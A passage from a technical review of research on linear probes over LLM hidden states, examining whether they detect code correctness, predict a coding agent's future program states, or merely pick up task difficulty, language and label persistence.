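Unlike the scores for the other properties, the probe scores for well-formedness barely change across layers. On Pro, the probe for Laguna scores 0.76 at layer 1 and never gets above 0.78, while the probe for Qwen scores between 0.72 and 0.74 at every layer. Yet working out whether a program in a large codebase parses should take more than one layer.

Silva and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to label imbalance. Verified contains only Python, which both models write well, so the probe has few broken programs to learn from. Pro adds three other languages, including TypeScript, and only 52 to 57% of its labels are positive. They say the same mismatch explains why the probe fails to transfer.

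This explains the low scores on Verified and the failure of probes trained there. It explains less well why probes trained on Pro also fail on Verified, scoring 0.55 or lower. Those probes were trained on plenty of examples of both labels, and a rare label in the test data doesn't by itself lower an AUC. If they had learned to detect code that doesn't parse, they should rank at least some of Verified's broken programs below the intact ones.

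A more likely explanation is that the probes on Pro mostly detect the programming language or the project, though this is only an inference from these numbers. If the check fails much more often in one language than in another, a probe can score well by detecting the language alone. Almost any line of code shows the language, which would explain the high score at layer 1. On Verified, all the code is Python, so the language can't help the probes.

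The low positive rate on Pro also suggests this. The code doesn't parse or compile at 43 to 48% of tokens, a surprisingly large share for models that rarely write broken Python. Some projects may fail the check from the start, for example because a compiler can't find a dependency. The label would then identify the project but carry little information about the agent's edits. Separate scores for each language would show whether this is right.

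### Probes on finished code

Studies of single functions avoid some of these problems because the model is given a complete program and a task description, with no edits or test results that could reveal the answer. A probe that succeeds here must be using information from the code or the task description.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in the hidden states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They showed each model a correct and an incorrect program for the same task, one at a time, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They repeated this for a number of tasks, took the direction along which the differences varied most, and scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay along it.

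The test was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing gives 25%. With a direction fitted on tasks from the same benchmark, the models picked correctly 50 to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries, and 41 to 61% on HumanEval, which has short, self-contained problems. Using the models' stated confidence gave at most 41%. Picking the program the model assigned the highest probability gave only 5 to 6% on BigCodeBench, far worse than guessing.

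That last figure suggests a problem with the test. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three incorrect ones came from other language models. The models evidently assigned higher probability to other models' code than to the reference, so the two kinds of code differ in ways unrelated to bugs. A direction that tracked the style of the reference solutions would do well on this test without detecting errors.

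A second experiment removes the difference in authorship by having each model write ten programs per task, which are then ranked using the direction. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on that benchmark put a working program first less often than a random choice did for all four models. For OpenCoder, the direction did so 6.8% of the time and random choice 7.6%. On HumanEval, the direction did better than chance for two models, the same for one and worse for one. Directions fitted on a few synthetic examples did somewhat better, though few of the differences between methods were statistically significant. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues conclude that the models represent correctness, but leave open whether the signal comes from the logic of the code or from superficial patterns.

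### Isolating the bug

Ribeiro returned to this question with a partly new team in August 2026. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried 576 combinations of model, data and method on the same four models. They varied the prompt, the tokens at which they read the hidden state, and the way they computed the direction. One alternative was to subtract the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct ones:

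$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Only this simple difference generally worked better than the original method on both benchmarks. Averaging the hidden state over the whole program worked best on BigCodeBench, and reading it at the last token worked best on HumanEval.

The source of the training examples mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy across all set-ups was 52% for directions fitted on BigCodeBench itself, 35% for those fitted on MBPP+, a set of beginners' exercises, and 22% for those fitted on synthetic tasks. On HumanEval the decline was smaller, from 50% to 43% for MBPP+ and 42% for synthetic tasks.

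Ribeiro and colleagues then built pairs of programs that differed only in the bug. They made one small change to each reference solution, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the changed program if it failed the tests. If irrelevant differences in style had made the earlier directions worse, these pairs should have produced a better direction.

On new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench, the resulting direction identified the correct program 83.3% of the time. On the original choice between four programs, its accuracy was 19.6%, below chance and far below the 56.7% for a direction fitted on ordinary wrong answers. Part of the failure came from reading the wrong layer, since accuracy rose to 32.9% when the researchers chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own programs. On HumanEval, accuracy fell much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

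Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. Differences in authorship could also explain the result. The damaged copies share the reference solution's style, so a direction fitted on them can't capture that style. If style helped the earlier directions on the choice between four, this direction would lose that advantage. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but under either one, reasonable methods can find different "correctness directions".

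By contrast, *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that one direction governs correctness in two models of up to 7 billion parameters, and that changing the hidden state along it has a causal effect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a direction can influence the code a model writes and still poorly predict whether code from elsewhere is correct.

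### Changing the benchmark or the language

Larger and newer models give higher scores, but the scores still depend heavily on the benchmark. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) tested four models on programs they had written themselves, which avoids the problem of authorship. Reading the hidden state at the last token of the code gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, but only 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench when the models worked from short instructions. A network that read the hidden states of the whole program did not consistently improve the results.

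SWE-bench tasks resemble BigCodeBench more than they resemble puzzles, and they are harder because the agent sees only part of the codebase. Yet Silva and colleagues' probes for full correctness reached 0.73 to 0.83, at least as high as Klassert's on BigCodeBench. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ, but it fits the suspicion that the probes on agents benefit from test results and from information about whether an edit has taken place, neither of which was available to Klassert's probes.

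In November, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared several such signals on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs, then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each was correct. The simplest signal is the probability of "yes", which requires no probe. The others come from the hidden state just before the answer. One uses only a six-dimensional part of that state, chosen so that swapping it between two inputs also swaps the model's answer.

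The researchers trained each probe on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on different problems, in either the same language or one of the other two. The table gives the average AUC for predicting whether the program is correct.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
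| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Direction from paired programs | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Probe on the six-dimensional part | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

In a new language, the score of the model's own answer barely changes, while the ordinary linear probe's score drops by 0.09 on one model and 0.17 on the other. For Qwen3-Coder, the three hidden-state signals still score 0.035 to 0.055 higher than the model's own answer, although the linear probe's lead is no longer statistically significant. For gpt-oss, none of the three is significantly better than the model's own answer.

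Linear probes for Qwen3-Coder transferred better from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench than in the other direction. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench. A probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for a probe trained on LiveCodeBench and 0.815 for asking the model. Klassert had found better transfer from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench for the same model, 0.82 against 0.90, with a different type of classifier that read the hidden states from when the model wrote the code.

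Silva and colleagues' probes lost 0.05 to 0.09 between their two benchmarks, which is within this range. They didn't test transfer between languages or between agents. In a research proposal, *Software Engineering in the Latent Space*, Monperrus treats as an open question whether such representations stay stable across models, languages and rewrites that don't change a program's behaviour.

Even the signals that survive may have little to do with the code itself. A probe can score well in the table by recognising problems that the model tends to fail. Campos and colleagues therefore also computed the AUC using only pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same problem. In a new language, this within-task AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every signal and both models. Across problems, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before the model had written any code had an AUC of 0.891,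 as high as that of the probe with access to the finished program.

For gpt-oss, the trained signals reached higher within-task scores, from 0.69 to 0.78, when the language stayed the same, so that model's hidden states do contain information about the particular program. Most of this advantage disappeared in a new language. We have no comparable figure for coding agents because Silva and colleagues report only scores that pool all tasks.

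## Predicting the code many steps ahead

To find out whether hidden states reflect later versions of the program, Silva and colleagues kept the same kind of probe and changed the label. Let $\sigma(t)$ be the step that contains token $t$. A probe with lookahead $k$ reads the hidden state at token $t$ and predicts a property $\phi$, such as passing the tests, of the program as it will stand at step $\sigma(t)+k$:

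$$\hat{y}^{\,\phi}_{\sigma(t)+k} = \mathrm{probe}_k(h_t^\ell)$$

In these terms, the latent programming horizon is

$$H = \max\{\,k : \mathrm{AUC}(k) > 0.5\,\}$$

The lookahead is the number of steps from the hidden state to the program, not to the edit that produced the program. That edit can happen at any step up to $\sigma(t)+k$, even before the hidden state. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the horizon comes from this.

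### The curves

Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each $k$ from 0 to 50 to predict, from a hidden state, the label that applies $k$ steps later. They left out the last 50 steps of every run because hidden states there don't have labels at every distance. The table gives approximate AUCs for Laguna's full-correctness probe at the best layer.

| Benchmark | $k=0$ | $k=25$ | Plateau, up to $k=50$ |
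|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

On both benchmarks the score falls steeply at first, then flattens around $k=25$. Silva and colleagues compare the shape to a hockey stick.

The 25-step figure marks this bend, but the signal continues beyond it. Both plateaus lie above 0.5, so by the definition Laguna's horizon would be at least 50 steps, the longest distance in the experiment. Silva and colleagues note that outcomes remain weakly predictable even that far ahead. Still, 25 steps is the more cautious figure, because a score that no longer depends on distance is unlikely to reflect foresight about particular edits. It could reflect task difficulty, for instance, which is the same at every step and would help a probe about equally at 30 steps and at 50.

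The Qwen experiment gave curves of the same shape on both benchmarks, with the layers in the same order. Silva and colleagues plot these curves but don't state the values. For Laguna, the probes for the other three properties also score higher as $k$ approaches 0.

None of the curves has an uncertainty interval, which matters much more for a score of 0.52 than for one of 0.65. The ten runs of a task share its difficulty, so the number of independent cases is closer to the number of tasks in the test set than to the number of hidden states. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, reused Laguna's runs on Verified and estimated a standard error of 0.019 for a probe's AUC across 142 tasks. Their figure doesn't carry over directly because they compared only runs of the same task, but with a standard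 error of that size, a score of 0.52 would be about one standard error above chance. Reporting the best of five layers can also raise a score slightly when the true value is near 0.5.

### The effect of leaving out the last 50 steps

Only 12,183 of the 22,714 runs, or 54%, reach 50 steps, and the share ranges from about 40 to 60% depending on the model and benchmark. The main curves exclude shorter runs and the last 50 steps of longer ones, so a 60-step run contributes hidden states from its first 10 steps, and a run at the 100-step limit contributes its first 50. The curves therefore use fewer than half of the steps in the dataset, with none after step 50, and give the most weight to the longest runs.

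Selecting long runs biases the sample. Bouzenia and Pradel, whom Silva and colleagues cite, found that agents' failed runs are consistently longer than their successful ones, so the filter probably removes many quick successes. It also removes the last part of every run, when the agent has had the most time to get the code right.

The filter also seems to raise the scores at $k=0$. Laguna's best layer had an AUC of 0.73 on both benchmarks with the full dataset, but about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro with the reduced sample. Silva and colleagues call the difference slight and attribute it to the different test set, but on Pro it is about 0.09. One possible cause is that early steps more often come before the first edit, a phase that a probe can easily recognise. If so, the curve falls steeply at the start partly because its starting point is unusually high.

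A less obvious problem is that the filter depends on how long the run continues after each step. A hidden state from step 5 enters the sample only if the run lasted at least 55 steps, and one from step 45 only if it lasted at least 95. Within the sample, the step number therefore gives a minimum length for the run, which nobody watching the agent at that step could know.

Leaks of this kind can be large. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a failure predictor for another coding agent. It scored 0.63 when given the first quarter of each run, but 0.57 when given a fixed number of steps of about the same total size. Finding the first quarter requires knowing the run's total length, and a predictor given only that length scored 0.61. They also found that hidden states from the Silva runs encode length with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98, so a probe could easily use the step number as a cue. It is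 unknown whether this affects the lookahead curves.

Silva and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a much milder filter, for $k$ up to 15. This left out only the last 15 steps and kept 90 to 99% of runs. For both models and both benchmarks, the AUC again rose steadily as $k$ approached 0, and the layers kept their order. The loss of so many runs in the main analysis therefore can't explain why the AUC falls with distance. But this check stops at 15 steps, so it can't confirm the bend at 25 or the plateau. Extending it to $k = 30$ would cover the bend and still keep more runs than the main analysis.

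### Code that is already on disk

For example, the agent might edit the code at steps 8 and 40 of a 60-step run. The filter would keep only the first 10 steps. The table shows three of the predictions a probe would have to make from those steps.

| Hidden state | Lookahead | Program to predict | Edit that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 20 | Step 30 | Step 8, two steps before the hidden state |
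| Step 10 | 35 | Step 45 | Step 40, 30 steps after the hidden state |
| Step 5 | 25 | Step 30 | Step 8, three steps after the hidden state |

At step 10, the program of step 30 is already on disk, because the agent makes no edits in between. Predicting whether it will pass its tests is therefore the same as working out whether the current program passes. A prediction from step 10 concerns an edit that the agent has yet to make only if $k$ is at least 30. A correct prediction at $k=35$ would be impressive, because the agent will read, test and think for another 30 steps before it makes that edit.

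The prediction from step 5 lies in between. Its lookahead is 25, but the relevant edit is only three steps away, and the agent may already have found the bug and written down its planned fix by step 5.

This run contains no long-range case for $k=25$. Only steps 1 to 10 remain, and the programs 25 steps later, at steps 26 to 35, all result from the edit at step 8. That edit is one to seven steps away during steps 1 to 7, under way at step 8, and already made by steps 9 and 10. The run would therefore count towards the score at 25 steps while testing foresight over at most seven.

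Label persistence is the tendency of a property to stay the same over many steps. One cause is that the agent makes few edits, with a median of two per run, so long stretches without any change are normal. A label can also stay the same after an edit, for example when an agent rewrites a function three times and fails the same test each time. Silva and colleagues describe their probes as predicting the outcome of edits up to 25 steps before the agent makes them. This description is accurate only for cases in which the edit is that far ahead, and they don't report how many there are.

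### What a probe without foresight would score

We can calculate how much of the curve persistence could produce. Suppose a probe's score predicts, with some accuracy, whether the code passes now, and depends on the future label only through the present one. Then, among hidden states whose code passes now, those whose code will still pass later score no higher on average than those whose code will break. The same holds among states whose code fails now.

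Two proportions describe how closely present labels match future ones. Let $a$ be the share of future positives that are positive now, and $b$ the share of future negatives that are positive now. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 hidden states lead to passing code 25 steps later, and the other 700 lead to failing code. If the code already passes for 120 of the 300, then $a = 0.4$. If it also passes now for 70 of the 700, then $b = 0.1$.

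The AUC at lookahead $k$ is the chance that a random future positive outranks a random future negative. Their present labels can combine in three ways:

| Present labels of the pair | How often | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Future positive passes now, future negative fails now | $a(1-b)$ | $\mathrm{AUC}(0)$ |
| Future positive fails now, future negative passes now | $(1-a)b$ | $1-\mathrm{AUC}(0)$ |
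| Both have the same label now | $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0.5 |

Multiplying each chance by its frequency and adding up the three products gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}(k) = 0.5 + (a-b)\,\bigl(\mathrm{AUC}(0)-0.5\bigr)$$

The probe's lead over chance at 25 steps is its lead at 0 steps multiplied by $a-b$. If the code never changes, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and the probe scores as well at 25 steps as at 0. If the present label is unrelated to the future one, $a$ equals $b$ and the score falls to 0.5. In the example with 1,000 hidden states, $a-b$ is 0.3, so a probe with an AUC of 0.77 for the current code would score $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.27$, or about 0.58, for the code 25 steps later.

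The same relation appears in research on training with mislabelled data. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen et al., 2015) derives it for data in which some negatives are labelled positive and some positives are labelled negative. In predicting many steps ahead, the future label acts as a faulty copy of the present one.

Menon and colleagues further showed that the ranking with the best AUC on the faulty labels also has the best AUC on the true labels. This matters because the derivation uses only one probe, while Silva and colleagues trained a new one at every distance. Under the assumption, if $a$ is larger than $b$, a probe trained on labels from 25 steps later would ideally learn to rank hidden states just as the probe for the current code does.

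The formula can also be turned around to find the persistence that would reproduce the reported scores. For $k=25$ it gives

$$a-b = \frac{0.55-0.5}{0.77-0.5} \approx 0.19 \ \text{(Verified)}, \qquad a-b = \frac{0.65-0.5}{0.82-0.5} \approx 0.47 \ \text{(Pro)}$$

The plateaus would require about 0.07 and 0.31.

If agents never break passing code, so that $b$ is 0, these values mean that persistence would be enough on Verified when about one in five of the programs that pass 25 steps later already pass at the time of the hidden state. On Pro, nearly half would have to. This condition seems easy to meet on Verified but is more demanding on Pro, particularly since Laguna's median run there has four edits, which give the label more chances to change.

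This calculation shows only that persistence could explain the curves. Silva and colleagues don't report $a$ or $b$, but anyone could compute both at every distance from the labels in their public dataset, without running a model. If $a-b$ on Verified were 0.05 at 25 steps, persistence would account for only about a quarter of the probe's lead over chance.

### The case for anticipation

Silva and colleagues have several reasons to interpret their curves as anticipation. The score declines smoothly with distance, and the pattern appears in two models from different developers and on two benchmarks. Their shuffled-label control at lookahead 0 makes it unlikely that the probes merely fit noise.

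They also cite networks that clearly do look ahead. One is the chess program Leela. Another, studied by Taufeeque and colleagues, plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and its internal state encodes the moves it plans to make up to about 50 steps ahead. Other studies they cite found that a language model's hidden states can reveal, while it is still reasoning, whether its answer will be correct.

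Coding agents probably have some foresight. In the SymPy example, an agent that has read the function and found the path that skips the assignment has most of what it needs for a fix several steps before it makes the edit. The filter also supports this reading in one respect. It keeps the early parts of runs, so many of the hidden states come from before the first edit, when the current program always fails its tests and the present label can't help a probe tell the states apart. If the probe still ranks the states that lead to working code above the rest, it must be using some other information.

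The shape of the curves, on the other hand, is no evidence for either reading. Persistence also weakens smoothly with distance, because more edits fall in between. As a crude model, suppose that the label flips at random with the same probability $f$ at every step, in either direction, and that passing and failing are equally common. Then

$$a-b = (1-2f)^k$$

One flip about every 31 steps on Verified, and every 67 steps on Pro, would match the scores at $k=25$. With these rates, the model predicts scores of 0.51 on Verified and 0.57 on Pro at $k=50$, slightly below the reported plateaus of 0.52 and 0.60. It produces a curve that is steep at first and nearly flat later without assuming any foresight.

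Real runs differ from this model because they all start from failing code and a fix often lasts. The slightly higher plateaus could reflect something that stays constant throughout a run. But we would expect labels that change occasionally to produce a hockey-stick shape.

The order of the layers also fits both readings. According to the formula, persistence shrinks every layer's lead over chance by the same factor, so a layer that is best for the current code should also be best for later code. The ratio between the leads would be a sharper test. If one layer has an AUC of 0.76 at $k=0$ and another has 0.63, their leads are 0.26 and 0.13, and under persistence alone the first lead should remain twice as large as the second at every distance. If the middle layers lost a smaller share of their lead than layer 1 as $k$ increased, they would have to contain information about the future beyond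 the present label. Silva and colleagues have these curves for every layer but comment only on the order.

The comparison with chess and Sokoban is also limited. Researchers in those studies looked for particular future moves, and a network can't predict its next ten moves by assuming that it will repeat the current one. Whether the code passes its tests is a much coarser target, and assuming that the result won't change is often correct.

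### Separating the readings

The simplest control is a baseline that repeats the present. For the robot on a grid, the corresponding baseline of Jin and Rinard outscored all but one of the probes for future states. For a coding agent, the baseline would take the true current label and predict that it will still hold $k$ steps later. Its score follows from the same formula with $\mathrm{AUC}(0)=1$:

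$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{repeat}}(k) = 0.5 + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

With the values of $a-b$ that would reproduce the curves, this baseline would score about 0.59 on Verified and 0.73 on Pro at $k=25$, both higher than the probe's scores.

Such a comparison would put the probe at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it has to infer the present label from the hidden state. A fairer baseline is the probe trained for $k=0$, applied without retraining to the labels 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues already have this probe and the one trained for $k=25$. If the $k=25$ probe ranks those labels no better than the $k=0$ probe, training on future labels has added nothing, and there is no reason to claim foresight.

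A stricter control would score only the cases in which an edit falls between the hidden state and the program. In the 60-step run, this removes the prediction from step 10 with $k=20$ and keeps the one with $k=35$. This control doesn't completely remove the effect of persistence, because a program that fails before an edit often fails after it. Comparing only hidden states with the same present label solves this. A probe with no information beyond the present label would then score 0.5, however slowly labels change. The steps before the first edit are one such group.

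Cases with an intervening edit are more common at large $k$ and in runs where the agent makes many edits, so the sample would not represent all runs and its makeup would change with $k$. Researchers would have to report the sample size at each $k$ and compute the baseline on the same cases.

Another way around the problem is to count lookahead in edits instead of steps. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar for fiction, counting lookahead in story events. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model then marked 23,355 main events and recorded whether each one changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes used the hidden state at the end of one event to predict which kinds of change would occur in later events. A lookahead of 1 meant the next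 event that had not yet begun, so the probes never predicted something the model had already written.

The measured horizon depended heavily on the baseline. The probes beat a constant guess based on how common each kind of change is for at least four events ahead in all four models, and for nine in Gemma. Jung and colleagues then accounted for what the text already revealed by training predictors on only the text up to the same point. The probes beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. Silva and colleagues compared their curves only with chance.

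Jung and colleagues also give confidence intervals, which they computed by resampling whole stories because events within a story are not independent. For coding agents, the natural equivalent would be to resample whole tasks. Jung and colleagues warn against looking for a sharp end to the horizon, because fewer stories are long enough to test longer distances. At the longest distances they examined, only 5 to 12 stories remained for each model.

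In a typical coding run, a horizon measured in edits would be short, because there is seldom much to predict beyond the next edit or two, however many steps the agent takes between them. A signal that reaches 25 steps ahead might therefore reach only one edit ahead. That could still be real foresight about whether the agent's next change will work, but it would be much less than a plan for a long series of changes.

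Even when two programs have the same present label, the step number may help predict their future labels. An agent at step 45 has usually had more time to find the bug than one at step 5, so its chance of having working code 25 steps later may differ even if both programs fail now. A baseline that predicts from the step number alone can measure this effect. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) used such a baseline for agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator. The target was a measure of how strongly an earlier exchange about a plan still affects the hidden states. On new tasks, the step number alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.575, and a probe on the hidden states gave 0.847. The probe evidently picked up more than the passage of time, but its score without the baseline would overstate how much more.

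Even with all these controls, a probe's score could reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, probes on early hidden states from the Silva runs predicted final success with an average AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

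## Telling a failing run from a hard task

Agents fail far more often on some bugs than on others. A probe can therefore predict failure by detecting that a bug is hard, without detecting anything about the run in progress, but it will then also predict failure for attempts that succeed. A bug's difficulty doesn't change during a run, so detecting it would raise the probe's score at every lookahead.

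### Two bugs, twenty runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework. The same agent tried to fix two bugs ten times each, and it solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor with no information about the individual runs could score each run by how often the agent failed at that task. It would give every attempt at django-10914 a score of 0.1 and every attempt at django-10973 a score of 0.9.

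To get the AUC, we pair each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones and check whether the failed run has the higher score.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Failed run's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | higher |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | lower |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied |

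A tie counts as half, so the AUC is

$$\frac{81 + 0.5 \times 18}{100} = 0.90$$

Among runs of the same task, however, the predictor gives every run the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. It separates harder bugs from easier ones but can't pick out the one attempt at django-10973 that will succeed.

The within-task AUC measures only this second ability. It compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model:

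$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u A_u}{\sum_u n_u}$$

Here $A_u$ is the AUC among the runs of task $u$, and $n_u$ is the task's number of pairs, which is the number of successful runs times the number of failed runs. A task that the agent solves five times out of ten has 25 pairs, one that it solves nine times has 9, and one that it always or never solves has none. The measure therefore covers only tasks with mixed results, which in the Silva dataset are 203 of the 500 Verified tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen.

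### What a pooled score is made of

An ordinary AUC, which pools all runs, is a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC over the other pairs. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.99, which again gives 0.90.

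The share of pass-fail pairs that come from the same task, $w$, becomes very small as the number of tasks grows. If an agent solved each of 500 tasks in five of ten runs, there would be 500 × 25 = 12,500 same-task pairs out of 2,500 × 2,500 = 6.25 million, or 0.2%. The real share is smaller because many tasks have the same result in every run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report 0.068% for Laguna's runs on Verified. At that share, if a probe's within-task AUC rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and its performance on the other pairs stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by only about 0.0003.

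A pooled AUC can't show whether a probe detects that a run is going wrong or only that the task is hard, because either kind of information would rank many pairs of runs from different tasks correctly. Difficulty alone can produce a very high pooled AUC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models in the SWE-agent harness. They scored each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task. This score used nothing from the run itself, yet its pooled AUC was 0.945, higher than most published failure predictors achieve.

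### Why new tasks don't solve the problem

Silva and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that were not in the training data. A probe therefore can't score well by memorising which tasks are hard, but it can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, measured how predictable difficulty is. They used a model from educational testing that gives each agent $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

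$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier ones. Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of new tasks from their text and from a language model's ratings. Their predictions of which agents would succeed on unseen Verified tasks had an AUC of 0.841. Part of that accuracy depended on the reference solution and the tests, which the agent doesn't get, but the AUC was still 0.786 when the ratings were based on the bug report alone.

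These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is because the data include strong and weak agents. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718. It would score 0.5 with a single agent, so the figures from Ge and colleagues aren't directly comparable with those for a probe on one model. A cruder predictor by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, which used the words of the bug report and the name of the repository, reached only about 0.60 on unseen tasks. Both results are still above chance, even though the predictions were made before the agent had done anything. A hidden state from a model that has just read the bug report could easily contain the same cues.

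### Hidden states in the first ten steps

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the stored tokens of the Verified runs in the Silva dataset back through the two models. They saved the hidden states from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 at the end of the agent's response at steps 1, 3, 5 and 10. For each combination, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the run would eventually succeed, and tested it on new tasks. Because of memory limits, they excluded Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens, which left 142 Laguna tasks with mixed results.

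| | Laguna | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with mixed results | 142 | 174 |
| Average within-task AUC | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| Significant results after correction for multiple tests | none | one, with an AUC of 0.551 |

A fault in the method is unlikely to explain the low scores. The probes identified the repository with an AUC of up to 1.00, and a probe given a feature that encoded the outcome also scored 1.00.

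A small signal may still exist. The standard error for Laguna was 0.0193, and a conventional test detects an effect of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. The smallest AUC that the study could reliably detect was therefore

$$0.5 + 2.8 \times 0.0193 \approx 0.554$$

A true value of 0.53 could easily have gone unnoticed, while one of 0.60 almost certainly would not.

For comparison, the researchers trained a baseline on only the length of the text so far, its logarithm and the number of steps. On Laguna's runs, this baseline had a higher pooled AUC than the best hidden-state probe at all four steps, by 0.03 to 0.09, but its within-task AUC was close to chance, at 0.502 to 0.503. This is probably because much of the text early in a run is the bug report and the first files the agent opens, so its length depends mostly on the task and hardly at all on how well the attempt is going.

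The length of a whole run can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on Verified. Failed runs tended to be longer when the same agent was compared across tasks, but shorter when different agents were compared on the same task. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which is enough to produce the first pattern. The second comparison is confounded by differences in the agents' ability and working habits. Only repeated runs by one agent on one task hold both the agent and the task fixed.

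### Could better training find the signal?

One objection to these results is that training each probe on all tasks together rewards it most for recognising difficulty, so it might miss a faint sign that a particular run is going badly.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested whether a hidden-state probe can tell a failing answer from a hard problem. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. After four tokens of an answer, the probe predicted whether it would be correct with an AUC of 0.849 across all problems pooled together. Among answers to the same problem, the AUC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare.

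Bulut then subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of its answers and trained a new probe. This removes whatever all the answers to a problem share, including its difficulty. The new probe scored 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32, so a little information about the individual answer emerges on average. Most of this information came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

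Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried something similar on the SWE-agent runs, using features of the visible text rather than hidden states. Their predictor, trained directly on pairs of runs of the same task, had a within-task AUC of 0.526 at step 1 and 0.547 at step 5. A probe trained this way on Laguna or Qwen might also do slightly better than 0.51, but neither result suggests a large gain.

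*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a within-task AUC of about 0.50 from the visible text of the first 20,000 tokens, in a study of 147,002 runs. This support is only partly independent because the two studies share an author and 67,074 runs.

### Later steps and weaker agents

The signal grows as a run proceeds, at least for some agents. Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten steps, the within-task AUC of a predictor based on visible text rose from 0.509 at step 1 to 0.598 at step 10. Every step included the same runs, so short runs dropping out didn't cause the rise. For Laguna, a similar text-based predictor was near chance in the early steps and reached 0.656 with the complete run.

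Other agents showed no such signal. For Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model with 480 billion parameters, the within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from step 2 to step 20. This fits a broader pattern of failures being harder to predict in stronger models. At step 10 of the SWE-agent runs, the AUC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that within-task AUC tended to be lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66 across 17 models on a benchmark of assistant tasks. The AUC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual figures are very rough because the dataset has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, roughly 59 per model. The models also differ in more than capability.

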